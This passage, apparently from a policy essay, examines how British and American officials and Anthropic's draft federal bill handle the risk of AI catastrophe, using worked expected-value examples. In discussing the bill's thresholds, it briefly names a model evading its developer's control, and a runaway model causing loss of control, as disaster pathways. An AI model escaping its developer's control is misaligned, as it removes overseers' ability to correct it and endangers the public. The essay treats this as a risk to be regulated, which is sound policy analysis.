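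On 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies to listen when their scientists warn of severe dangers. If they can't adequately control the risks, he said, "do not release the system". He promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". For now, it plans to use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems and is considering changes to a cybersecurity bill that would require serious incidents and near misses to be reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected that the plans contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* also quotes her concern that the reporting duty might cover only the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

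Later that month the government announced £165 million for work on biological threats (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Better defences would help whether a foreign company, a criminal or a runaway model caused the harm. They would do less about a loss of control than a rule requiring developers to show their safeguards before release. A minister who takes the risk seriously but can only ask companies not to release dangerous systems has to rely on their judgement of which systems are dangerous.

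### Growth, China, doubt and trust in companies

Economic growth is one of the four main reasons officials have given for holding back on safety rules. Britain's chancellor, John Healey, says that AI can benefit "every firm, community, hospital, school", and Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. Growth is a good reason to want AI, but a safety rule usually delays AI's benefits rather than preventing them. Suppose a new generation of AI would raise Britain's annual income of about £3 trillion by 1%, and a rule delays it by three months. The delay costs about £7.5 billion, which is worthwhile if the rule lowers the probability of a £1 trillion disaster by at least 0.75 percentage points. An official who thinks the rule would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points should reject the rule. The case for the rule would also be weaker if the delay drove companies abroad permanently.

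Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argues that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weaker one to modest rules. His conclusion depends on the size of the American lead and how much a rule would slow American companies, and he gave no figures for either. If American companies were eight months ahead, and a rule added one month to each new generation of models while Chinese developers lost no time, the lead would last eight generations, or more than four and a half years at seven months per generation. A two-month lead would be gone in just over a year.

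The administration has also been willing to risk some of that lead for other reasons. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American AI chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the H200, one of its advanced chips, to China. Officials could answer that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. But those sales are hard to justify if the race is so close that a month of testing might lose it.

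Doubt about the forecasts is reasonable, since specialists disagree enormously. In January 2026 a reply in the House of Lords said there was ongoing debate about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). The next month a government whip, Lord Leong, said that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament (2026)). But officials who doubt the warnings should still give them some weight. An official who thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 20% chance that the worried researchers are right and it is 10%, should act on a risk of about 2.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the view the official thinks is probably wrong. Trump went beyond doubt when he said, without offering evidence, that the warnings were about things that won't happen.

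Some officials want companies to take the lead in slowing down. "I don't see what you see in the lab," David Sacks wrote to Altman and Amodei, adding that they should slow down if their unreleased models were that scary and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that the law lets any company stop, and Geoffrey Irving, who is far more worried about AI, made much the same point. Amodei's decision to delay a training run in November shows that a company can slow down. However, one company's pause doesn't bind its competitors, and Anthropic had already given that as its reason for dropping its promise to pause.

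Sacks's remark is also a rare case of an official openly describing a gap between what he and the companies knew. He was telling them to act on evidence he hadn't seen, though as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers he could ask to see it. Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge liability claims. That may well be true, but companies that fear such claims presumably think an attack is possible.

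### The law that Anthropic drafted

Companies try to influence governments' legal powers over them as well as officials' beliefs. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill in Congress, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Politico had obtained the draft and described its contents.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger that it would kill or badly injure over 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other agency could halt a model by itself. Evaluators registered with the department would inspect developers regularly and report an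 imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*).

Anthropic calls these "sensible policies" and says it has argued for them since June. A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models" and would require testing, published findings, independent evaluation and strong security. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion were already in California's law.

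Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. The threshold also depends on the size of a possible disaster rather than the expected harm. A model with a 90% chance of causing $900 million in damage (an expected $810 million) would stay below it, while a judge might be able to halt a model with a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage (an expected $100 million). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that none of the recent incidents the companies have disclosed did damage on that scale. To act, the government would have had to show that something much worse than the Hugging Face attack was imminent.

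One reason to involve a judge is that a government that can stop any model at will could use that power against a company it dislikes, and the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in this part of the bill. In June the government suspended two of Anthropic's models under export controls. If the bill's limits also apply to those controls, officials would need a court order to suspend its models that way again.

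The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 in 2025, while arguing that federal rules would be better than a patchwork (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In June 2026 it wrote that states should keep their full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent only if its own bill is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote that bill, has been rewriting it to override only less strict state laws.

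Ferguson warns that companies may use safety to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. Anthropic's June framework gives some protection against this because it would exempt most start-ups. It would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A greater worry may be that a large company gets the rules it finds least burdensome. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, and few independent researchers can afford to compete with that. Anthropic's lobbying doesn't make the framework wrong, and legislators could keep its tests and reports while lowering the threshold.

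### What legislators believe

Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of MPs or members of Congress how likely an AI catastrophe is. The nearest thing in Britain is a campaign statement that ControlAI persuaded 125 politicians to sign between December 2024 and the spring of 2026. The statement recognises a risk of extinction from AI, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) describes the campaign as unusually fast and cheap.

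The statement is not a survey of politicians' views. ControlAI sought out the 125 signatories, and even if they all sit in Parliament, they make up less than a tenth of its two Houses. Someone could honestly sign the statement whether they put the risk at 0.5% or 50%. A politician who didn't sign may disagree with it, dislike campaign statements or never have seen it. The signatures also came before the attack on Hugging Face.

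Bills give some idea of what individual American legislators want. In September 2025, well before the incidents, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. These senators favour stricter rules than most companies have accepted, so politicians are not all less cautious than the industry. But a bill, like a signature, doesn't show how great its author thinks the risk is, and senators sometimes propose bills they don't expect to pass.

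There is better evidence on the public's views. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". Only 34% of the machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed said that slower development would make them most optimistic. The questions were worded differently, and the researchers answered 21 months earlier, before the attack. In a 2025 British poll, the public also wanted far stricter AI rules than its government did (Perrigo, 2025, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*). On pace, at least, Trump seems further from the public than from the researchers.

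### When a politician may accept more risk than an expert

Experts have no special right to decide how much risk a country should accept. An engineer can calculate how many more people will die if the speed limit rises, but whether shorter journeys are worth those deaths is a political question. Suppose scientists and a president agree that a policy carries a 2% risk of disaster, and the president accepts it because he thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be worse. The scientists may think him reckless, but he is entitled to make that choice if he understands the risk, tells the public about it and has to answer for the decision.

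Winning an election doesn't make anyone's estimate of the risk more accurate. When Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", he was partly explaining why he would tolerate more risk, and voters can judge that reason for themselves. He also said that the dangers wouldn't happen, which is a factual claim that the scientists are better placed to judge. Both statements support the same policy, so it is hard to know whether he would keep it if he came to believe Hinton. British ministers say that the dangers could be severe but have not published a limit on the risk they would accept from frontier AI.

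Voters also need information, but Hinton briefed the senators in private, and the administration kept its rules for examining frontier models from the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in a November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This suggests that voters hold politicians responsible for AI, but the question combined the two subjects. Someone angry about a local data centre's effect on electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

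Elections are also a weak check on rare disasters. If a policy carries a 1% risk each year, a politician with two years left in office has a 98% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong. Some of the people at risk also have no vote. If an American model disables a British hospital's computers, British patients can't vote against the American president who declined to regulate the model. Narayan made a similar point in October when he called Britain's dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power".
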